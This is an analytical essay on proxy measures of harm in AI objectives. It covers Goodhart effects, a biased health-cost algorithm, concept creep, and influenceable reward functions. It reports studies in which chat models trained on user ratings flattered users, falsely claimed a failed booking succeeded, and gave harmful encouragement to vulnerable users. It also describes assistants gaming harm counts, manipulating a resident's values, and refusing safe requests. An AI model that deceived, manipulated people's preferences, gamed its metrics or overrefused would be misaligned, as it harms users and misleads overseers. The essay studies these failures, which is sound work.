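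With only ten plans to choose from, the lowest prediction would be about 13.1 injuries, and the true number for that plan would be about 18.6. Searching a hundred times as many plans lowers the predicted number by 7.6 but the true number by only 1.5. The chosen plan is still better for the home than an average one. A designer who knows the two variances can correct the prediction, although in this example the correction wouldn't change which plan ranks first.

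A few very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 gives carers so much paperwork that they stop reporting injuries. Under such a plan, the predicted count is 0 but 30 injuries occur. An assistant that examines ten plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. One that examines 1,000 has a 63% chance, and one that examines 10,000 is almost certain to find one. Either will usually choose such a plan if it finds one. A trial with ten plans would probably have suggested that the measure was safe. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure extremal Goodhart and warns that it is hard to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

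*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between the measure and the goal falls towards zero very slowly as selection gets stronger. If they follow a power law, under which huge errors are rare but not negligible, the correlation can become negative, in which case improving the score further makes the real outcome worse.

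Errors can also cause trouble when they depend on the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that an optimiser can't make things worse in this way if errors are independent of the true value and very large ones are rare enough. The paper found that large errors are rare in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that training a language model hard to raise these scores can make its replies worse, probably because the replies that most mislead the reward model tend to be bad. The paperwork plan has the same feature, since its prediction is most wrong where its true harm is greatest.

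### Health-care costs as a proxy for need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need the help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, companies and hospitals apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

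The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including her diagnoses, medicines and costs but not her race, to predict the cost of her care the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores and medical records covering 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were.

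At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995.

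The algorithm went wrong because it used the cost of care to represent need. Patients who couldn't get treatment cost less, so it rated them as needing less help. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. The researchers suggest that poorer access to care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination all contribute to this difference.

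To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably achieve less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance.

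The researchers then trained three new algorithms that differed only in their label, the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
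| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three algorithms predicted costs and illness reasonably well, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy might have seen little reason to prefer one. But changing the label from total costs to illnesses nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each score band.

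The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, confirmed the result, and calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They then began working with the manufacturer on a better version. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) used the case to argue that developers should model the causes of their data, including unequal access to care.

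The number of chronic illnesses is a better proxy for health than cost. But a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it enters the record, so patients who rarely see a doctor may still seem healthier than they are. The count also treats mild arthritis and heart failure as equal.

### Training on users' approval

Companies can train a chat assistant to earn its users' approval, for example by rewarding replies that get a thumbs-up. Users often know whether a reply has helped them, so approval is a natural proxy for benefit. But users may also approve of a reply because it tells them they are right, or because they haven't noticed its mistakes.

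On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

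The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The new version did well on most tests before release, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it on 28 April and later promised to block releases over concerns like the testers', even when the metrics look good.

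Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied training on ratings in a controlled experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

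In another task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

The most worrying result came from conversations resembling therapy. The researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement, and described these users in the conversations as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while giving everyone else suitable advice. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training. The average outcome across all users would also have barely changed, although the vulnerable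 users were much worse off.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's test scores. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

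Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and the researchers accept that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are all much weaker than today's best models. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments don't establish this. Still, the booking task doesn't depend on gullible users, because anyone can rate a response highly if they can't see its mistake.

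### Four ways to lower measured harm

The booking assistant got better ratings by hiding a failure. A system that aims to reduce measured harm could do the same, and it has at least three other ways to improve its score without helping anyone. Suppose the care home has 40 residents. The 30 who are steady on their feet have 6 injuries a year between them, and the 10 who are unsteady have 14.

- Detect less: if carers report only half of all injuries, the count falls from 20 to 10.
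- Change who is counted: if the assistant persuades the manager to send the unsteady residents to another home, the count falls to 6. The 14 other injuries still happen, but somewhere else.
- Change the standard of comparison: if the assistant counts only injuries worse than those usual for a resident's age, many broken hips may no longer count.
- Have fewer people: if the home stops admitting new residents, the count eventually falls to zero.

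The manager can block each of these. Inspectors can look for unreported injuries, and researchers can follow everyone who lived in the home at the start of the year, even if they move. The manager can also forbid changes to the standard during the year. To stop the assistant from benefiting from empty rooms, she could score it on injuries per resident rather than total injuries. But sending away the unsteady residents would then reduce the score from 20/40 = 0.5 to 6/30 = 0.2, so she would still need to follow them after they moved.

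### Smart's objection

A well-known objection in moral philosophy is also based on reducing suffering by having fewer people. Karl Popper had proposed replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". In 1958, R. N. Smart asked in *Negative Utilitarianism* what a ruler should do with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would reduce suffering, because everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so Popper's principle would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought using it would plainly be wicked.

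Counting only people who already exist doesn't answer his argument, which relies only on the suffering of people already alive. It does answer a related argument that an objective which counts future people's suffering but not their happiness will never favour creating them. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes one such view, antinatalism, on which human extinction is better than survival even if the extra people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off. But an objective that ignores future people would also allow a factory to bury poison that will leak in fifty years.

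Measuring harm against a default works better, because the measure can then include lost happiness. Suppose a resident has five years to live, and each year would bring her 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. Killing her painlessly would prevent 15 units of suffering. But if the default is to leave her alone, killing her would deprive her of 5 × (10 − 3) = 35 units of well-being, so it would harm her greatly.

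This protects people whose lives would go well, but not someone whose remaining life would contain more suffering than happiness by the system's calculation, even if she wants to live. It may also favour preventing births, because a child who is born can be harmed by ending up worse off than she could have been, but a child who is never born has no well-being to compare with a default. Persuading people not to have children would prevent all harm to future generations, so an optimiser could choose to do that unless the loss to the would-be parents was greater.

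A third reply is to add constraints. Popper had two other principles, which Smart summarises as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a ruler who killed everyone would seem to break both. Smart answers that we oppose tyranny because it causes misery in the long run, which it could not do if everyone were dead. If we treat the principles as independent, he says, anyone who takes reducing suffering seriously should override them.

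The second part of this answer is unconvincing. Someone can take suffering seriously and still refuse to kill people to reduce it, and a designer can give a constraint priority over everything else. But it is hard to know which constraints to write. A ban on killing doesn't prevent an optimiser from discouraging births or letting sick people die. The designer could ban those too, but the optimiser would still search the options she had forgotten to ban.

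Smart himself suggested counting happiness as well. Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, similarly says that most of us want humanity to continue because we see something positive in it. A principle that only minimises suffering gives no weight to that positive value.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that ordinary utilitarianism, which maximises happiness minus suffering, has a similar problem. It implies that someone who could kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings should do so. Knutsson finds this worse, because killing to create happiness seems more objectionable than killing to prevent suffering. He adds that human extinction might not minimise suffering, since wild animals would remain. This is a reasonable defence of negative utilitarianism against its main rival, but it doesn't help a designer who wants a safe objective,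 because under either theory killing everyone could be right, depending on what the system predicts would happen afterwards.

Counting happiness also requires a way to combine it across people. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley applies results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to AI objectives. A system that maximises total well-being would rank a vast population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, very happy one. A system that maximises average well-being can favour adding one tortured person over adding many happy people. If 100 people each have a well-being of 100, adding 100 people at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one tortured person at −100 lowers it only to about 98. Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications, including these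 two.

### Refusal and overprotection

A chat assistant can avoid causing harm by refusing to help. Suppose a carer asks how much paracetamol would be dangerous for an elderly resident. A good answer gives an honest carer 1 unit of benefit, but one asker in 10,000 would use it to poison somebody, doing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 1,000/10,000 = 0.1, so answering has a net benefit of about 0.9. But an objective that counts only harm scores an answer at −0.1 and a refusal at 0, so the assistant would refuse, even if only one asker in a billion were dangerous.

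The refusal may lead to harm if, for example, the carer guesses and gets the dose wrong. A score based only on the assistant's replies would miss this. So would a measure that takes refusal as the default, because refusing could then never count as harmful.

To detect overprotection, developers have to test an assistant on safe requests as well as dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One assistant refuses all 1,000. Another refuses 9 of the dangerous requests and 20 safe ones, so it gives one harmful answer and 970 useful ones. A test that counts only harmful answers would rank the first assistant higher. If each useful answer is worth 1 unit, the second is better only if its harmful answer does less than 970 units of harm.

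Tests that focus on misuse don't allow this comparison. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Such tests would miss a needless refusal, just as they missed GPT-4o's flattery.

The safe questions should include some that resemble dangerous ones, such as the carer's question about paracetamol, because an assistant is more likely to refuse those by mistake. Developers also need to check whose questions are refused. The second assistant wrongly refuses only 2% of safe questions, but all 20 refusals might go to people asking for help with abuse they have suffered, because their questions describe violence.

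## How the meanings of harm and trauma have widened

Haslam (2016) argued in *Concept Creep* that psychology's concepts of harm now cover much more than they used to. His examples were abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. A concept creeps horizontally when people extend it to new kinds of case, and vertically when they extend it to milder ones.

### Bullying

The Norwegian psychologist Dan Olweus began the systematic study of bullying in the 1970s. According to The Conversation's *Do we claim bullying too often?*, his definition covered only intentional, repeated behaviour by someone more powerful than the victim.

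Later researchers relaxed all three conditions for bullying, and some counted greater popularity or skill with technology as power. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne treat this as vertical creep in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*. The concept of bullying also crept horizontally, expanding from children to adults at work, from intimidation to shunning, and from the playground to the internet.

Suppose pupils at a school hurt each other in 100 incidents a year. Of these, 60 are intentional, 40 of those are by a more powerful pupil, and 15 of those are part of a repeated pattern. Under Olweus's definition, which requires all three features, the school has 15 cases of bullying. It has 40 if we drop repetition, 60 if we also drop the power imbalance, and 100 if we drop intention too. Including 20 cruel messages that pupils sent from home raises the total to 120, eight times the original figure, though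 the pupils' behaviour has not changed.

The two directions are sometimes hard to separate. A definition that no longer requires repetition includes trivial insults, but also a single severe beating, which may be worse than a month of teasing.

### Four changes in the meaning of "trauma"

Haslam and M. J. McGrath describe four changes in the meaning of "trauma": from bodily to psychological, from extraordinary to ordinary, from direct to indirect, and from individual to collective. Baes, Vylomova and colleagues (2023) explain in *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology* that the word referred only to physical wounds in the late nineteenth century. By that definition, the lorry crash would have caused Priya trauma only if it had injured her body.

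Priya's nightmares count as trauma once the word covers psychological injury. If it also covers ordinary events, a scrape in a car park might count, and Baes and colleagues mention people who use "trauma" for a disappointing exam result. If it covers indirect experience, Priya's sister might have a trauma from hearing about the crash. The official criteria for PTSD have not steadily widened in this way, since DSM-5 tightened the rules for people who only learn about an event. The word can also be used collectively, for a whole town or country. After the 2016 presidential election, a newspaper ran an article on whether Americans were experiencing a collective trauma.

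### Measuring severity from neighbouring words

Baes and colleagues tested whether psychologists had begun to use "trauma" in milder contexts. They analysed 825,628 abstracts from psychology journals between 1970 and 2017, in which the word appeared 25,382 times. Words that appear near a term give some evidence of its meaning, so the researchers collected those within five places of "trauma", after removing grammatical words such as "the".

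They scored these neighbours with the help of an existing survey, in which 1,827 people had rated 13,915 English words between them. One rating, v, runs from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy), and the other, a, from 1 (calm) to 9 (excited). A word's severity is

s = (10 − v) + a

and can range from 2 to 18. "Murder", with ratings of 1.48 and 6.24, scores 14.76, while "calm", with 6.89 and 1.67, scores 4.78. (The paper prints both scores one point lower, apparently because of a slip in reversing the first scale, but a constant difference doesn't affect a trend.) The severity of "trauma" in a given year is the average score of its neighbours, with each word counted as often as it appears.

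Severity fell slightly between 1974, the first year with enough data, and 2017. The correlation between severity and year was −0.30 for all neighbouring words and −0.37 for nouns, so time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The result for all words barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

The researchers also found that severity tended to fall after the word became more common. This fits Haslam's suggestion that a successful concept attracts researchers, who then apply it to new topics. However, they used a statistical model to estimate at least nine effects from 35 yearly figures, so the result is weak evidence that popularity caused the change.

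The method can't identify which events psychologists called traumatic. Suppose one abstract describes "trauma after murder and torture" and a later one describes "a school programme that helps children recover from trauma". The words around "trauma" are much gentler in the later abstract, but the children may have seen murders. More research on treatment could lower the severity score even if psychologists' idea of trauma stayed the same. The word ratings date from 2013, so they also don't account for any change in the meanings of the surrounding words since 1970.

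Researchers look for horizontal creep by measuring how varied a word's contexts are. A program converts each context into a list of numbers, so that similar contexts get similar lists, and then calculates the average similarity between the lists. According to Baes and colleagues, Vylomova and colleagues had earlier applied this kind of method to psychology abstracts. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, the contexts of "trauma" became more varied, and the word became less closely associated with "physical" and more with "psychological", "stress" and "sexual". This is reasonable evidence that its meaning shifted from the physical towards the psychological, but more varied contexts aren't necessarily milder.

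### Later studies and concepts that did not become milder

Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) found in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* that the severity of both words rose between 1970 and 2018, in psychology abstracts and in a general collection of American texts. They had expected it to fall, as it had for "trauma". In the abstracts, time accounted for 73% of the variation in the severity of "anxiety", a far stronger trend than the one for "trauma". The word that appeared most often near "anxiety" in the 1970s was "test". By the 2010s, the two most common were "depression" and "disorder", which both have high severity scores.

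Psychologists may have begun to use "anxiety" mainly for serious illness, or to describe ordinary worry in the language of illness. Only the second change would be concept creep, but either could raise the score.

Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, applied the measure to the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. They found no significant trend for "trauma" or "anxiety", but the severity of "depression" rose. When they controlled for how closely they estimated each text resembled writing about mental health, the year no longer had a significant effect. "Depression" can also refer to the economy or the weather, so its average severity may have risen simply because journalists wrote more about the psychological kind. A change of topic might also explain the fall in the severity of "trauma" in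 psychology abstracts.

Pisl and colleagues found that the names of specific mental disorders, taken together, appeared in milder contexts over time. But when they examined 19 of these names separately, 18 showed no significant trend and the other appeared in increasingly severe contexts. The overall decline in severity may therefore reflect a change in which disorders the newspaper wrote about.

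Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, call the evidence for vertical creep mixed. They propose measuring a word's pleasantness, breadth and intensity separately. One of their new measures counts how often writers put a word such as "severe" or "devastating" before "mental illness". If writers do this more often over time, "mental illness" alone has presumably become less intense.

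Two papers from 2026 add evidence but don't settle the question. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* compared word meanings in the 1910s and the 2000s. "Abuse", "addiction", "harassment" and "trauma" ranked fairly high among words that had become more negative, while "prejudice" had not shifted much. However, a more negative meaning is not necessarily a broader one. *Semantic Shifts of Psychological Concepts in Scientific and Popular Media Discourse* found that popular Russian texts blur psychological terms that scientific texts keep distinct. It compared two kinds of writing rather than two periods, so it is evidence of loose usage but not of widening over time.

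### Levari's experiments

Haslam suggested that people might have widened their concepts of harm because severe violence and hardship had become rarer. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether rarity can have this effect. In one of its seven studies, 48 Harvard students saw 800 computer-generated faces, each for half a second, and judged whether each person was a threat. The faces ranged continuously from not very threatening to very threatening, based on other people's ratings.

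At first, half the faces came from the more threatening end of the range. That proportion stayed the same for one group of students and fell in steps to 6% for the other. By the end, the second group was more likely to call a given face a threat than at the start, while the first group's judgements had stayed about the same.

In another study, 84 students decided whether to allow proposed scientific experiments. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical, according to ratings from an online panel. For one group, the share later fell to about 4%, and those students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals. One such proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would make them itch.

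The other five studies used dots ranging from purple to blue, with 21 to 91 students in each. As blue dots became rarer, students called more of the purplish ones blue. They did so even when they were warned that blue dots would become less common or told to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

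A likely explanation is that people judge each case partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently. A neutral face may look harmless after a run of scowls but unfriendly after a run of smiles. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes later research supporting this explanation. The effect shrinks or disappears if the few remaining clear cases become more extreme, so that ambiguous cases keep their relative position. Other studies found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not men's, so it may also depend on what people have learned from their culture.

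Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on similar sequences, and it made the opposite mistake. It identified only 61% of the cases in the rarer category, because a system that minimises its total errors can do well by favouring the more common category. A classifier trained this way might overlook harms as they became rarer, while the people checking its work became more sensitive to them.

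Levari and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about historical change than about behaviour in the laboratory. All the participants were students at one university, and each judged hundreds of cases in a session, whereas concept creep supposedly took decades. The researchers tested warnings and payments only in the experiments with dots. They also didn't give students a written definition of a threat or an unethical experiment, though having one might have made the students' judgements steadier.

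### Words, thresholds and values

Suppose reports of abuse at a care home double in ten years, although staff treat residents exactly as before. Carers may now write "abuse" where they used to write "rough handling", without judging the incidents any differently. The manager may have lowered the threshold for abuse, so that shouting counts as well as hitting. Or staff may have come to value residents' privacy, and now object when a colleague enters a bedroom without knocking.

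Studies of neighbouring words are mainly evidence about how people use words. We can't learn from the use of "trauma" in psychology abstracts or "depression" in the *New York Times* whether anyone would judge the same event differently today.

To tell whether a threshold has moved, researchers need to apply the old and new standards to the same cases, as with the change in the cut-off for high blood pressure. Haslam and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Fabiano and Haslam of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM. The criteria for mental disorders did not generally loosen between 1980 and 2013, although those for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and some eating and substance use disorders did. This is stronger evidence about diagnosis than any count of words, and it goes against the idea that every concept of harm is widening.

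Thresholds also vary between people. In *Harm Inflation*, McGrath and Haslam developed a questionnaire with 66 short descriptions to measure how broadly people understand bullying, prejudice, trauma and mental disorder. According to Haslam and colleagues, people with a broad concept of one tend to have broad concepts of the others. Women, political liberals and people prone to negative emotions tend to have broader concepts, but younger people don't. If the concepts have widened over recent decades, people of all ages must have changed together, or the change must be small.

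Levari and colleagues' study of research proposals also concerns thresholds. Students had to allow or forbid each experiment, so the change was in their decisions, not just in how they used the word "unethical". But their values may not have changed, because changing the other proposals they saw was enough to change their answers.

Evidence about values is harder to find. Haslam and colleagues cite a study of Google Books in which the language of harm-based morality became much more common from about 1980, while the language of four other kinds of morality didn't show the same rise. This suggests that people became more concerned about harm, but the study only counted words. Haslam and colleagues also report that people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think that a man who had treated a female colleague in a sexist way deserved punishment. That links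 broad concepts to moral judgement at one point in time. To show that values had changed, researchers would need to ask people in different decades how bad the same incident was, and describe it fully enough that nobody had to guess the facts.

### Error or moral learning

McBain reports in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war* (2022) that Haslam did not expect his paper to draw him into a political argument. Haslam thinks concept creep has both drawbacks and benefits. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether it is good or bad.

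Critics worry that a broad concept of trauma can harm the people who hold it. Baes and colleagues cite research by Jones and McNally suggesting that such people may be more susceptible to post-traumatic reactions. If Dan believed that any frightening drive could do lasting damage, he might watch himself for symptoms and become more distressed. But a correlation between broad concepts and distress wouldn't show that the concepts cause the distress, because people who are already prone to negative emotions also tend to have broader concepts.

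Broadening may also make severe cases seem less serious. According to Xiao and colleagues, experiments suggest that broader definitions can lead people to judge trauma less severe and less important to society. People with mild distress may take up appointments that others need more. Pisl and colleagues describe a possible vicious circle in which high estimates of how common mental illness is prompt awareness campaigns, the campaigns lead more people to interpret their problems as illness, and the estimates rise again.

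Defenders of wider concepts can point to children whom a narrow concept of abuse leaves out. Suppose a boy's parents never hit him but leave him hungry and alone for days. If "abuse" covers only violence, a social worker may have no category for his case, though the neglect may damage him as much as beatings would. Haslam and colleagues argue that defining such neglect as abuse recognises it as a problem. The same argument applies to a girl whose parents constantly threaten and humiliate her. Emotional abuse can be hard to verify, so her case calls for careful investigation, but the difficulty does not justify excluding her.

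Wider concepts may also help people get treatment. Haslam and colleagues report a study in which people with broader concepts of mental illness viewed seeking help more favourably. Asian American participants tended to have narrower concepts than White Americans, which partly explained their less favourable attitudes. Seeking help would benefit someone with untreated depression, but it might lead someone with ordinary sadness to take drugs they don't need.

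*A new paradigm for defining trauma* argues that more events should count towards a PTSD diagnosis. It describes the symptoms as the nervous system's adaptive response to an overwhelming threat, so a diagnosis need not imply that the patient is weak or defective. This could reduce stigma, but it doesn't remove the concern about resilience, because someone can still become preoccupied with a response that her doctor calls adaptive. The paper acknowledges that its claims need more research.

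The neglected boy is the strongest example of moral learning. He was badly off before anyone called his treatment abuse, so widening the concept corrected a mistake. The exam result is the weakest example, because one disappointment rarely has the lasting effects that make trauma a useful category. Horizontal creep is often easier to defend than vertical creep because a new kind of case can be as bad as the old ones. Vertical creep is less of a problem if we grade cases by severity instead of only deciding whether they count. For example, a school can record a single insult without treating it like a year of beatings.

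Critics can also draw an argument from Levari and colleagues' experiments. If people widen a concept only because clear cases have become rare, they haven't learned anything about the new cases. In the reverse experiment, students called fewer dots blue when blue dots became more common. This supports the critics, because moral knowledge shouldn't disappear whenever worse things happen. But a judgement can have a poor cause and still be right. It may be wrong to trick people into using a plant that makes them itch, even if students notice only when nobody is proposing anything worse.

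## Objectives built on values that change

If people's ideas of harm can change, designers have to decide whether an AI objective should change with them. A fixed definition goes out of date. For example, a system built on the psychiatry of 1970 would still treat homosexuality as a disorder. A definition that follows people's current views avoids this problem, but it lets the system improve its score by changing those views. If a care home's assistant is designed to minimise whatever residents object to, it can do so by persuading them to object to less.

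### Influenceable reward functions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this dilemma into mathematical form. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system acts at each step, its action changes the state of the world, and a reward function scores the result. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

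The standard model has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′
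- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

An action can change a person as well as the world, so she may score the same event differently afterwards. If no policy is best under every reward function she could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which of those reward functions should count.

In their simplest example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the idea, so he gives the step that turns him into a conspiracy theorist a score of −100. After that he welcomes more exposure and gives each further step a score of 100. If we add up the scores as Bob gives them, three steps of exposure earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which beats leaving him alone. Judged by his original values, the system should never expose him, although it always should if judged by his new ones.

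Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can fit both this story, where it seems obvious that Bob's new values shouldn't count, and one where the influence seems desirable. For example, Bob could be a stroke patient who hates physiotherapy until it helps him walk again. The numbers could be identical in both stories, so an optimiser can't use them to tell which kinds of influence are legitimate.

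### A two-year example

Suppose the care-home assistant is planning two years of care for Nora, a resident who values her privacy. Under plan 1, it puts no camera in her bedroom. Under plan 2, it shows her stories about falls throughout the first year until she wants a camera, then installs one in the second. Under plan 3, it installs a camera at once, and by the second year she likes being watched over.

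With her present values, Nora gives a score of 5 to an ordinary year without a camera, 4 to a year of stories and −5 to a year with a camera. With the values she would have after plan 2 or 3, she would give 9 to a year with a camera and 0 to any year without one. Plan 1 doesn't change her values. The totals are:

| Plan | By her earlier values | By her values at the time | By her later values |
|---|---|---|---|
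| 1. No camera | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| 2. Stories, then a camera | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 3. Camera at once | −5 − 5 = −10 | −5 + 9 = 4 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

An assistant that follows Nora's earlier values leaves her alone. One that follows whatever values she holds at each moment frightens her into wanting a camera, and one that follows her later values installs the camera immediately.

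Whether plan 3 harms her depends on the same choice. By her earlier values, it leaves her 20 points worse off than plan 1. By her later values, plan 1 would have been worth 0, so plan 3 leaves her 18 points better off. We could instead compare the 10 she would have given plan 1 with the 18 she ends up giving plan 3, but that assumes she uses the same scale before and after her values change.

Scoring by Nora's values at the time becomes more dangerous as the assistant plans further ahead, because each extra year is worth 9 after the change and only 5 without it. Carroll and colleagues prove that when there are two reward functions and a permanent change between them, an optimiser that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if the long-run average reward is higher after it than it could be without it. An assistant that considered only the first year would leave Nora alone, but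 short-sighted systems have other faults. For example, a system that ignores the future has no reason to avoid clickbait, which wins clicks today but loses users' trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare existing training methods with these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks resemble the middle column, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chat assistant on people's comparisons of its finished replies is closer to the last column, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. This may help explain why such training can produce flattery.

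### Choosing for a later self

People face a similar problem when they make decisions for themselves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes spending over a decade deciding whether to adopt a child. He valued time with friends more than the life of a parent, but he had seen other people's priorities reverse when they had children. He proposes treating a person as a collective of selves with different values, and choosing by a weighted average of those values.

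In Nora's case, if her later values have weight w and her earlier values have weight 1 − w, plan 3 scores 18w − 10(1 − w) = 28w − 10. It beats plan 1 only if w is above about 0.71, and plan 2 never scores highest. So we can use the method to determine whether the camera harms her overall only after someone has set the weights, which is the subject of the second part of Pettigrew's book. The method also counts the values of a self that the assistant created. That seems fair when a person's values change because they became a parent, but much less fair when Nora's values change because a program has spent a year frightening her.

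Another of Pettigrew's examples is a problem for any test based on later values. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, and will wish she had. If we judge harm by the values she has afterwards, either choice harms her.

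The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a further difficulty in her work on transformative experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such experiences teach someone what a thing is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and change her core preferences or goals. Falling in love can do both, but tasting a durian does only the first. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Paul thinks other people's descriptions of the fruit aren't enough to tell you what it is like or how you will value it.

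The harm formulas take their utilities from the person affected. Before a transformative experience, she may not know what utility to give it, and afterwards the experience has partly shaped her answer. Asking other people who have been through it doesn't fully solve this, because it has changed them too. Paul and Cass Sunstein apply a similar point to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. In a paper on their argument, Pettigrew describes cases in which people judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values. So installing Nora's camera may have harmed her even if she thanks the home for it.

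### Preferences adapted to bad conditions

People also adjust their preferences to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose a care home stops taking residents to the garden, and after a year they no longer want to go. If we judge by their present preferences, keeping them indoors now does them little harm. An assistant penalized for unmet wishes could improve its score by discouraging wishes that are hard to meet.

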